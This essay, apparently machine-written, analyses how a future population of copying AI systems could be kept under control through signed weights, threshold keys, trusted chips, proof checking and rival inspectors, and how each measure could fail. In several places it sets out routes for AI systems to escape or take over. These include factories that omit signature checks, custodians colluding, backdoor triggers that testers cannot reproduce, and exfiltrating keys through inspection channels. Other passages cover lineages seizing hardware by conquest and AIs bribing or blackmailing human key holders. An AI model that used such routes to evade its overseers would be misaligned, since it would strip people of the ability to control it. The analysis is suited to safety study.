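Ownership matters little in the first row and a great deal in the last two. An outside party gives the best protection against the AI population, but it is also the hardest arrangement to maintain in an AI civilization, where AI systems by definition do all the work. If humans kept the keys while AI systems ran the factories, the factories could begin to leave out the signature check. If operators then replaced a quarter of their chips each year, a quarter of all chips would run any model after one year and all of them would after four, so keeping only the keys would just delay the loss of control.

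Outsiders can also lose control while still holding the keys. If they cannot judge for themselves whether a new master version is safe, they have to rely on AI testers, and the testers' reports then largely determine what the outsiders sign.

### A lock held by its prisoner

On the circularity view, signed weights and trusted hardware cannot restrain an AI population that controls its own keys and factories, because it can sign a new master copy at any time. Thomas Hobbes made a similar argument about kings and parliaments in 1651, in *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*. He wrote that "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound", because a sovereign who can repeal any law that troubles him was free before he repealed it.

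Hobbes's argument would still apply if the key were divided among nine members of the population, because he applied it to assemblies as well as to single rulers. It would also apply if humans had designed the chips and signed the first master. Hobbes held that the author of a law is whoever has the authority to let it stand now, so a conqueror who leaves a country's old laws in force makes them his own.

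*Of Common-Wealth* also distinguishes verifying a law from authorising it. Public registers and seals let subjects verify that a law comes from the sovereign, but the law's authority comes only from his command. Like such a seal, a digital signature verifies only the custodians' approval.

The political theorist Jon Elster once saw more promise in self-binding. His 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens* is named after the story in which Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without following it. In *Preface and Acknowledgments*, which opens a later book, Elster (2000) says that a remark by the historian Jens Arup Seip changed his view of constitutions: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are essentially self-binding, and he points out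 that Ulysses also put wax in his rowers' ears.

If Seip was right, custodians who described signed weights as self-restraint would mostly be restraining everyone else. This would be worse than a control that restrained nobody, because it would stop other instances from copying themselves or replacing the custodians, while the custodians could still bypass it.

The main chapter of *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes a passage from Spinoza that answers Hobbes. It argues that a king's fundamental laws are his permanent decrees, so ministers obey him completely when they refuse an order that breaks those laws. Similarly, Ulysses' crew ignored his shouts to untie him, and he thanked them afterwards. By this reasoning, a population could bind itself if its custodians kept to an earlier decision despite later demands.

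That leaves the question of why the ministers would hold firm. In *Parchment and Politics*, the legal scholar Daryl Levinson (2011) objects that courts and the separation of powers are not a sufficient explanation of how a society keeps its commitments, because the explanation must also cover why those institutions resist change. He does not conclude that commitment is impossible, and he describes ways legal and political arrangements become entrenched against opposition.

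In the story of Ulysses and the Sirens, the crew could refuse to untie him because they were different men and could not hear the song. If the rowers had been copies of Ulysses with nothing in their ears, they would have wanted to steer for the rocks too. AI custodians copied from the same master version as all the other AIs are in that position whenever they hear an argument for changing the master.

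But Hobbes's argument is weak where it treats the state as a single person with a single will. Millions of instances might each want a different master but disagree on which, or have no way to act together. The lock can then hold even though the population could open it together. Copies of one master version would probably agree more easily than any human nation, so this protection is weakest in the right-hand column of the table.

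### Accidents, small groups and open changes

On the threshold view, copy authority is worth having even if Hobbes is right about the population as a whole, because most failures involve far fewer instances. Suppose each of a million instances has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of trying to start an unauthorized copy. About ten will try each year, and all ten may succeed if nothing restricts copying. Under copy authority, they need either an unchecked chip or a signature. If signing takes five of nine key holders, and each holder independently has the same 1 in 100,000 chance of deviating, the chance that five deviate in one year is less than 1 in 10²².

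The lock also makes a large change harder to hide. A coalition that wants a new master has to obtain signatures, and a transparency log with a week's delay would publish them before any chip accepted them. If the coalition can't get enough signatures, it has to build new chips or alter existing ones, which takes factories, materials and time. Opponents with some power of their own could use the delay to gather support or withhold supplies. But if one lineage holds everything and its members agree, nobody will object to the change the log records.

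Supporters of the threshold view need to consider that copy authority could help a small group replace the entire population. Without it, the group would face rivals who could copy themselves just as freely. With it, five of the nine key holders could approve a new master, and if they also ran the registry, they could refuse to renew the old instances' leases. Copy authority raises the number of deviants needed for one unauthorized copy from one to five, but it may lower the number needed to replace everybody from a large part of the population to the same five. This trade-off is worthwhile only if those five are unlikely to fail together.

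### Guards who want to keep the lock

Hobbes pointed out that a sovereign can release himself from his own laws, but a law still stands if the sovereign never wants to repeal it. Shulman outlined this stability view for emulations, and the Forethought report by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman developed it for AI. They would staff the institution with tested AI instances that want to preserve it, reset the instances often and have them check one another.

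Shulman gives reasons why a mind might agree to be deleted and replaced after a short time. Some people agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that psychological continuity matters more than personal identity. For them, being replaced by last night's copy is like waking up without remembering the evening. Others might put their cause above their own survival. A soldier willing to die for her country might do so a hundred million times, provided other copies could take up her life's projects.

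Short terms also make conspiracy harder. An instance that expects to be deleted tonight has little to gain for itself from seizing power. Any plot that lasts longer than one term has to be passed on through notes or other instances, where inspectors can look for it.

This arrangement works well for holding a key share, because checking a request and computing part of a signature takes little time or memory. It is poorly suited to chip engineering, which requires long experience of a design. For such work, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that copies who have spent much less time on the problem should approve every insight or new design. These supervisors would only need to prevent catastrophes, not judge the value of each step. Even that may be too hard, since a supervisor who knew little about a design could easily approve a backdoor as small as the two-cell change that Dorschel and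 colleagues simulated.

### How copies would test one another

The simplest way to test an instance's loyalty is to put it in a simulated situation and observe what it does. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would simulate many crises in which disloyalty would be especially harmful. They expect the testers to be at least as capable as the instance, so the testers would recognise any clue that gave the test away and could leave the instance unsure whether the situation was real. Several testers with more computing power could test a more capable system by examining each of its decisions.

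Testers cannot produce every input that might trigger bad behavior. An instance could carry a hidden instruction to act against the master version, yet behave well until someone showed it the prime factors of a particular enormous number, which are easy to check but impractical to find. The trigger could also be a digital signature, based on the same mathematics that protects the master version, since any instance could check it with the public key but no tester could forge it.

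One remedy in the Forethought report is to supervise an instance whenever it receives an input that testers could not have produced. Another is to examine its internal computations. Testers might alter its beliefs directly, so that it was convinced it was not being tested. They might also monitor parts of its thinking for a change of goals without reading the argument that caused the change. The supervisors could then stay loyal even if the argument would have persuaded them too.

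Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution willing to spend heavily could eventually build highly transparent AI systems, but they do not claim that today's methods are good enough to do this.

When all the testers come from one master version, good tests can find an instance that has departed from it. But they can miss a fault in the master itself, because the tester would have the same fault and might regard the faulty behaviour as normal.

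### Drift or a change of mind?

A population of AIs may sometimes want a new master because it has learned something. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list three grounds for suspecting that an AI's values have drifted instead. Its wishes may clearly contradict explicit original values. A less informed copy, given an accurate summary of what the experienced one now wants, may be confident that these wishes break a rule nobody was supposed to break. Or the AI's conclusion may depend on something irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

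The last ground suggests a practical test. The institution could start many fresh copies of the original master, give each the case for a new master in a different order, and see whether they agree. If they did, the proposal would look more like learning than drift. But the old master would be judging whether to replace itself, and any mistake in its values could lead it to reject the correction.

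An institution that feared drift enough could go further and keep its systems away from troubling arguments, or stop philosophical inquiry altogether. Stephen Holmes's *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* opens with Rousseau's remark that it is absurd for the will to put itself in chains for the future. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe the extreme case to show that it is feasible, but they think it plausibly better for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that it endorses, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. With signed weights, the key holders would then have to sign whatever master copy the voters chose. If they refused, the voters would need another way to change the keys.

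### Nine copies are not nine guards

Peer checks, like threshold signatures, depend on guards that fail separately. The yearly risk of 1 in 82 million for a key divided among nine holders assumed that each had an independent 1% chance of being compromised. If the holders are copies, an error in their master version, or an argument that persuades every copy, could compromise all nine at once. With a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of such a common fault, the risk becomes

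1/1,000 + 1/82,000,000 ≈ 1/1,000,

about 80,000 times higher than before. The chance that the key falls into the wrong hands reaches one half after about 690 years.

If each holder has a 1% yearly chance of being compromised, and one in ten of those compromises has a shared cause, the risk from shared causes is 1 in 1,000, which is enough to ruin the protection. Shared causes could account for no more than about one in 800,000 of each holder's compromises if their risk is to stay as low as the independent risk. If the holders are exact copies of one AI, they may share almost every weakness. Nine holders would then be little safer than one, with a yearly risk near 1%.

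Majority votes have the same limit. Suppose each of nine judges has a 10% chance of getting a hard question wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about once in 1,100 questions. If the same questions mislead every judge, the majority will be wrong once in ten. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that a vote can eliminate drift that is effectively random, and they suggest using systems with slightly different backgrounds. Copies with different backgrounds know different things but still have the same weights.

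### Hanson's objection: shared values are expensive

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011) that successful organisms and organisations enforce shared values mostly on a small scale. For example, a brain is more unified than a species, and a firm is more unified than a nation. When parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. Hanson also doubts that a large mind's values can be separated from the rest of it and kept in a small file that every part shares.

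Resetting every copy to one version may also make the copies worse at their work. Copies that do different tasks learn different things, which may be hard to merge into one mind, and the version that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the coordination Shulman wants while sacrificing less. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation to start life with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay for its hardware.

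Supporters of stability have a good reply about the keys. A few custodians need shared values far more than a whole economy does, and Hanson accepts that shared values work in a team of that size. The approver could also sign separate masters for separate trades, so that specialists kept their skills. As for competition, the Forethought report assumes an institution powerful enough to keep less constrained rivals from operating, and such an institution could tolerate some inefficiency.

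Contracts may also need signed weights and trusted hardware to enforce them. If an emulation agrees to stop when its money runs out, leases and signature checks could stop it and also prevent its employer from making copies that the contract does not allow. Signed weights are therefore compatible with Hanson's property rights, although he would probably want many more masters than Shulman does.

The objection remains strong for factories, which need many specialists with long experience. But if lineages diverge as Hanson expects, they would probably share fewer faults and have less reason to protect one another, so they would make better guards than identical copies.

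### Ellen's objection: control leaks

Remmelt Ellen makes a more sweeping argument in *Forrest Landry on Jim Rutt show*, an online discussion of the ideas of Ellen's mentor, Forrest Landry. To stay aligned, an AI population has to keep sensing its effects on the world, modelling them, comparing them with its goals and correcting the differences. Each step misses some effects, and these misses accumulate. If each of the four steps handled 99% of harmful effects, about 4% would go uncorrected.

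Harmful variants that escape detection may then spread. Ellen argues that error correction favours the variants it cannot detect. If there are 1,000 harmful variants, ten of them undetectable, and each round of checks removes 90% of the others, about 11 will be left after three rounds. Ten of those are undetectable, so further checks hardly help. If those ten can multiply, harmful variants will become common again.

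A commenter replied that an aligned AI with undisputed power would notice this danger and prevent it with enough error correction that its instances would almost never become corrupted. Ellen answered that correcting errors at one level does not correct them at the next. Every bit of a weights file can be correct while the model misbehaves, and a checker that understands behaviour also needs to be checked. Greater intelligence does not guarantee detection either. *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite, can make a rat lose its fear of cats, although the rat is far more capable.

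Copy authority suggests a better reply than the commenter's. An undetected fault that arises in a running instance disappears at the next reset, so selection can act only on what survives resets, such as shared notes, new master versions and hardware.

Ellen's argument centers on hardware, which wears out, so an AI population has to keep making new parts. Components that happen to create the conditions for their own production will become more common, and those conditions can differ greatly from the ones humans need. Ellen concludes that such a population would necessarily cause human extinction, and reports Landry's estimate that this would take less than 500 years.

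The argument suggests that complete control is unattainable but does not prove it. Ellen says the post leaves out formal reasoning, and frames the question as whether the control that is possible exceeds the control that is necessary. Preventing every harmful effect of an AI population requires far more control than ensuring that only approved weights start. Restricting which weights start could therefore succeed even if preventing all harm were impossible, but the approved AIs might still do great harm.

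The argument matters most over very long periods. If a population chose a new master every four years for a million years, and its testers missed a harmful change only once in a million choices, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about 22%. A population could avoid these choices by never changing its master. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could accept complete stagnation. A population that never changed its master would still have to replace its chips, and the factories could leave the check out of any new batch.

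## Can authority be divided so that no group can authorize copies alone?

Authority over copying can be divided so that no single group can start unauthorized copies, but the division lasts only while the groups have different interests. Threshold signatures already divide a key among several holders. Similar methods can divide control over factories, inspections, software and the master version.

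### Separate powers

Even if chip design, manufacturing, inspection and the signing of master versions are each assigned to a different party, one or two of the four are enough to start unauthorized copies.

| Way to start unauthorized copies | Who has to take part |
|---|---|
| Hide a second key in the chip's design | Designers and inspectors |
| Add a backdoor during manufacture | Manufacturer and inspectors |
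| Sign an altered master version | Signers alone |

If each party independently has a 1% chance per year of being corrupt, each hardware attack has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 because it needs two corrupt parties. The signers can cheat alone, so their yearly chance is 1 in 100. Dividing the work protects against a bad signature only if another party can refuse it. For example, the registry could issue leases for a new version only after the inspectors had tested it. The signers would then need help from the registry or the inspectors, and the yearly chance would fall to about 1 in 5,000. However, any party with a veto can also block a genuine version, including an urgent repair.

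*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) makes the classic case for divided power by studying why people became willing to lend to the English government. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 for one year, but he did not repay it until 1628. Because the king could rewrite any agreement, lenders could not rely on his promises. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan or raise a tax, and it could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against it. Government borrowing grew more than tenfold in nine years.

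North and Weingast argue that such a settlement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that the main parties still have reasons to keep to it after making it. Parliament's side had already removed two kings, so the new king had to take the threat of removal seriously. He also gained from the bargain, because Parliament gave him enough tax revenue to fight France.

Historians disagree about how much the settlement itself achieved. According to *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012), critics argue that the most important reforms came gradually before 1688 and that interest rates on government debt did not improve sharply afterwards. Murrell (2009), in *Design and Evolution in Institutional Development*, contrasts North and Weingast's account of deliberate design with Friedrich Hayek's view that the settlement summarised earlier changes. Giving key shares to nine offices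 would not make them independent of one another, and if Hayek was right, formal checks may work mainly where power is already dispersed.

The comparison with England is weaker for agents that can copy themselves. In the 1680s the Crown issued new charters to many boroughs to influence who sat in Parliament. Those boroughs returned 104 members, only one of whom was from the opposition Whigs. The plan failed after James II turned on his own supporters as well. If every AI instance had a vote, a lineage could pack an assembly much faster by copying itself. Giving each lineage a fixed number of votes would prevent this, but a lineage could then claim to be two lineages to get more votes.

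The English Crown also depended on people it could not replace. It needed taxpayers and lenders, and North and Weingast think the uprising against Charles I would probably have failed if he had commanded a standing army. An AI lineage with enough chips could copy its own soldiers, engineers and judges, so it would have little reason to bargain with anyone.

The parties therefore have to divide the supply of chips, because a lineage cannot copy itself without hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest spreading the supply chain so that no state or bloc can make chips alone. They note that no state today has a complete domestic supply chain for the leading chips. Keeping it that way would mean giving up some efficiency and accepting that one party could halt production. Over decades, a determined bloc could learn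 to do the missing steps itself. The English balance did not last either, since the Crown's power, and with it the check on Parliament, declined in the later eighteenth century.

### Inspectors from rival lineages

Shulman's joint monitoring teams would include a copy from each rival lineage. They would watch for violations in every treaty member's territory, and each inspector would have its own way to alert the outside world. To hide a violation, a treaty member would have to corrupt or deceive every inspector, since one honest report would expose it.

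If each inspector independently has a 1% chance of missing a violation, all three members of a team will miss it about one time in a million. Letting any one inspector raise the alarm also increases false alarms. If each inspector wrongly raises the alarm in 1% of inspections, the team will do so in about 3%, and somebody has to investigate each false alarm.

Hosts would also worry about spying. Shulman would make all messages public and keep them short, so that they could not contain codes, and would regularly return the inspectors to saved states, erasing what they had learned. If the inspection team could send one byte per hour, smuggling out a terabyte of weights would take more than 100 million years, but a 32-byte secret key would take only 32 hours. The host would have to hide keys from the inspectors or limit messages even further.

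The inspectors are software, so whoever controls their hardware could show them false images or alter their memories. Shulman would protect them by running them inside an open-source program that all members could examine, but the program still has to run on a chip that both the host and the visitors trust.

### Hardware that rivals can each verify

The flexHEG proposals address this problem of trust between states. Petrie and colleagues observe that a trusted third party could inspect AI projects and report only whether they complied, but that major powers would struggle to find one they all trusted. Petrie and colleagues want the hardware to do this job instead.

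States would first have to agree on a design. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened an encryption standard called Dual_EC_DRBG. A review of a finished design might miss such a flaw, so they suggest that rival states design sensitive parts together and justify every choice to one another.

States that cannot cooperate so closely could duplicate the parts. All data would pass through two security processors, each designed and made by a different bloc, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would be useless unless the other bloc helped. The circuit that compares the outputs would still need protection, so the blocs might put one sealed enclosure inside another. Smaller countries could rely on the device as long as they believed the two blocs would not collude.

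In an example Aarne and Petrie give, duplicating the security parts might raise their share of the total cost from 5% to 10%. That exceeds the 5% limit for hardware that regulations require, though Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that high-level support could raise the limit to 20%. Duplication would therefore probably need strong political backing.

The blocs would also have to watch the factories. Each major bloc might keep a representative on site, and production machines could refuse to make a different chip without approval from an international body. A different party from the manufacturer would test every security processor. Inspectors would then take apart a random sample of the finished devices. If they examined one device in 1,000, and an attacker had slipped in 1,000 altered ones, the chance of catching at least one would be

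1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

assuming that the examination never misses an alteration. An attacker would also have to get past the earlier checks, but a handful of altered chips would usually escape the final one.

Someone also has to control the rules inside the chips. In the basic version that Aarne and Petrie describe, every major state or bloc has to sign a rule change, and each version of the rules expires after, say, three months. This stops one state from changing the rules alone, but it lets any state shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next version. A state that had secretly broken the protection on its own chips would have a strong reason to refuse. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority extend the current rules. But a majority could then publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres.

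In the long run, states able to make their own chips can leave the agreement by producing unprotected ones. Aarne and Petrie expect this to happen gradually, which would give the other members time to react.

### Proofs in place of trusted programmers

Signatures cannot show that a program is safe. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a mathematical proof that it obeys a written specification. An AI may write the program and the proof, but people write the checker that the hardware uses. If the proof is valid, it does not matter who wrote the program or why.

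This works because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A proof of 100 symbols, each a 0 or a 1, could be any of 2¹⁰⁰ strings, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, but a checker only has to read the 100 symbols it receives. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a 300-line checker for Metamath, a system for writing formal proofs. Rival parties could each write their own checker and require every checker to accept a proof.

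Copy authority suits formal proof because its basic rule is easy to specify. For example, designers could try to prove that a loader never starts a copy without five valid signatures and a current lease. A rule such as "don't harm humans" is much harder to specify. Tegmark and Omohundro also want proofs about the AI systems themselves, which would take much more work. They consider neural networks too messy to verify easily, so other AI systems would have to extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. In 2023 they acknowledged that AI could not yet verify code automatically at the level their plan requires.

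The main objection is that a proof covers a mathematical model of the hardware, not the hardware. Gaasedelen's attack on the Xbox One could have worked even if the start-up code had a valid proof, because the proof would have assumed that the chip carried out every instruction. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property of a finite machine has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. Their argument applies to the machine as modeled, and an attacker can use anything the model leaves out.

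Their answer is a list of research problems. Engineers would have to calculate how far a real device can depart from its model and derive firm limits on what it can do. Tamper sensors like those in the flexHEG enclosure would ideally come with proofs that they detect every physically possible attack. Chips would come from protected factories and have designs that make hidden changes easy to find. They want to rule out attacks such as a hidden capacitor that gains charge each time the processor runs a rare instruction and eventually opens a backdoor.

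Solving these problems would narrow the gap between model and hardware, but honest inspectors would still have to confirm that the chip really contained the sensors and circuits in the model. To defeat proof checking, the chip's makers would have to collude with its inspectors, or the people who write the specification would have to leave a loophole. The main advantage of proof checking is that the programmers could not defeat it.

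Unlike a signature scheme, which can weaken with age, a correct proof stays valid. But every new chip design needs a new model of the chip, and specifications also have to change. Tegmark and Omohundro would have the hardware enforce rules for changing the rules, such as a voting procedure, so the voters would control what the hardware accepts.

### Keeping the instructions out of the copy

Nanotechnology researchers faced a similar problem with machines that could build copies of themselves. A bacterium carries its own genetic instructions, so it can reproduce wherever it finds food. In the 1990s Ralph Merkle proposed a broadcast architecture, in which tiny machines would follow instructions sent by a central computer without storing all of them. A machine that could not receive the broadcast would be unable to reproduce, and ending the broadcast would stop every machine.

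Safety guidelines from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, recommended devices that depended on broadcasts to replicate. If a device did carry its own plans, the guidelines called for encrypting them so that any copying error would scramble them instead of producing a slightly different machine. The machines then could not evolve by natural selection. A hash check can similarly block altered weights, because any change to the weights makes the check fail.

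Many AI services already resemble the broadcast architecture. A phone that sends questions to a model in a data centre never holds the weights, so nobody can copy the model from the phone. But the data centre still holds the master version. Removing it from there would mean sending the weights to the chips piece by piece while they worked. If a one-terabyte model used all its weights for each word fragment, a connection of 100 gigabytes per second would take 10 seconds per fragment. Many chips could use the same broadcast for different conversations, but each conversation would be extremely slow. Any chip with enough storage could also record the broadcast and keep the model.

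The broadcaster has all the authority in this design, since it can change or stop every copy and needs no accomplice. Dividing the master between two broadcasters would reduce that power. Let W be the weights written as bits and R an equally long string of random bits. One broadcaster holds R and the other holds

S = W ⊕ R,

where ⊕ gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. Either string alone is random noise, but a chip that receives both can calculate S ⊕ R and recover W. The two broadcasters would have to collude to steal the master. If one of them changed its string, the hash of the result would no longer match.

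This doubles the amount of data to store and send, and a failure at either broadcaster stops new copies everywhere. Whoever trained the model also has to delete the original. Over a long period, both broadcasters have to keep operating, keep their strings secret from each other, and replace them whenever there is a new master.

### How separate parties become one

All these safeguards depend on parties that would lose something if another party cheated. If the parties' interests converge, the safeguards can fail even if no chip is broken and no key is stolen.

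The parties might merge voluntarily. Shulman expected that larger versions of his monitoring system could unite many lineages into a singleton, a single authority at the highest level, which he saw as a way to avoid destructive competition. But if mutual inspection succeeded to that extent, the inspectors would no longer represent rivals, and the conflict of interest that made their reports believable could disappear.

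Conquest is a more obvious threat. Aarne and Petrie give a simple model of when two rivals keep an agreement. Let w be the value of winning an AI race compared with keeping the agreement, d the chance that an unrestrained race ends in catastrophe, and p the chance that the first to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. If losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe, both sides do better by keeping the agreement when

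w(1 − d)p < 1.

With w at 1.5 and d at 10%, the agreement holds as long as p is below 74%. This threshold depends heavily on w. An AI lineage that wanted to fill all available hardware with its own copies might value winning ten times as much as sharing (a w of 10), in which case it would break the agreement if its chance of winning exceeded 11%.

Some lineages might also fear catastrophe less. Shulman imagines a war in which retaliation destroys 90% of the attacker's population. This would be a disaster for people, but a group of copies that did not mind deletion could rebuild its numbers on captured hardware. If w is 2 and d is one in three, a cautious party keeps the agreement when p is below 75%. A party that ignored the catastrophe would break it whenever p was above 50%, so even a small advantage from moving first could be enough to make it attack.

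The parties might also all adopt the same master version because it is the best. Suppose nine key holders start with unrelated AI systems, and each has a 5% chance per year of switching permanently to the market leader. After about 13½ years, there is an even chance that at least five share the same master. Those five could approve anything that their shared master favours. A rule against related masters would prevent this, but it would force some holders to accept less capable systems and tempt them to cheat.

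### What a human share would need

Human key holders could keep interests that differ from the AIs', because nobody can restore people from an AI lineage's master version. But their share in the keys could easily become a formality. If people held two of nine shares and any five were enough to sign, the holders of the other seven could always sign without them. To prevent the others from authorizing copies alone, people would need five of the nine shares or a separate key whose signature every chip required.

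People who hold some of the keys would also need to take part in inspecting the chip factories, because chips that skip the signature check can run copies without the keys. They would also have to judge for themselves what they were approving. Proof checking could help. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that people would only have to understand the specification and a short proof checker. They would still need inspectors and instruments that did not depend on the AI systems under inspection. Tegmark and Omohundro also warn that AI systems could persuade, bribe or blackmail small groups of people, which is a reason to spread the human share of authority widely.

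If refusing a signature shut down food and electricity supplies, the human key holders would almost always sign, so their veto would give them little control. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting chips run certain approved models permanently, even if the rules later change. People could then reject a new master without stopping the old one. However, nobody could withdraw a permanently approved model if it turned out to be dangerous.

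Finally, people would need some power that the AI population could not quickly replace. Parliament could restrain the English Crown because it controlled taxes and its side had shown it could remove a king. Aarne and Petrie note that whoever controls the AI systems in a largely AI military effectively controls the country. People who kept their keys but gave up the army, the factories and the power stations could do nothing if the AI systems ignored their refusal to authorize a copy. They would have to keep control of some of these, and probably do some of the work themselves, even though an AI civilization by definition does not need their work. Aarne and Petrie expect that states falling behind in AI may prefer to bargain early, while they still have military and economic leverage. People would have the same reason to secure their share of authority before AI systems take over the work.
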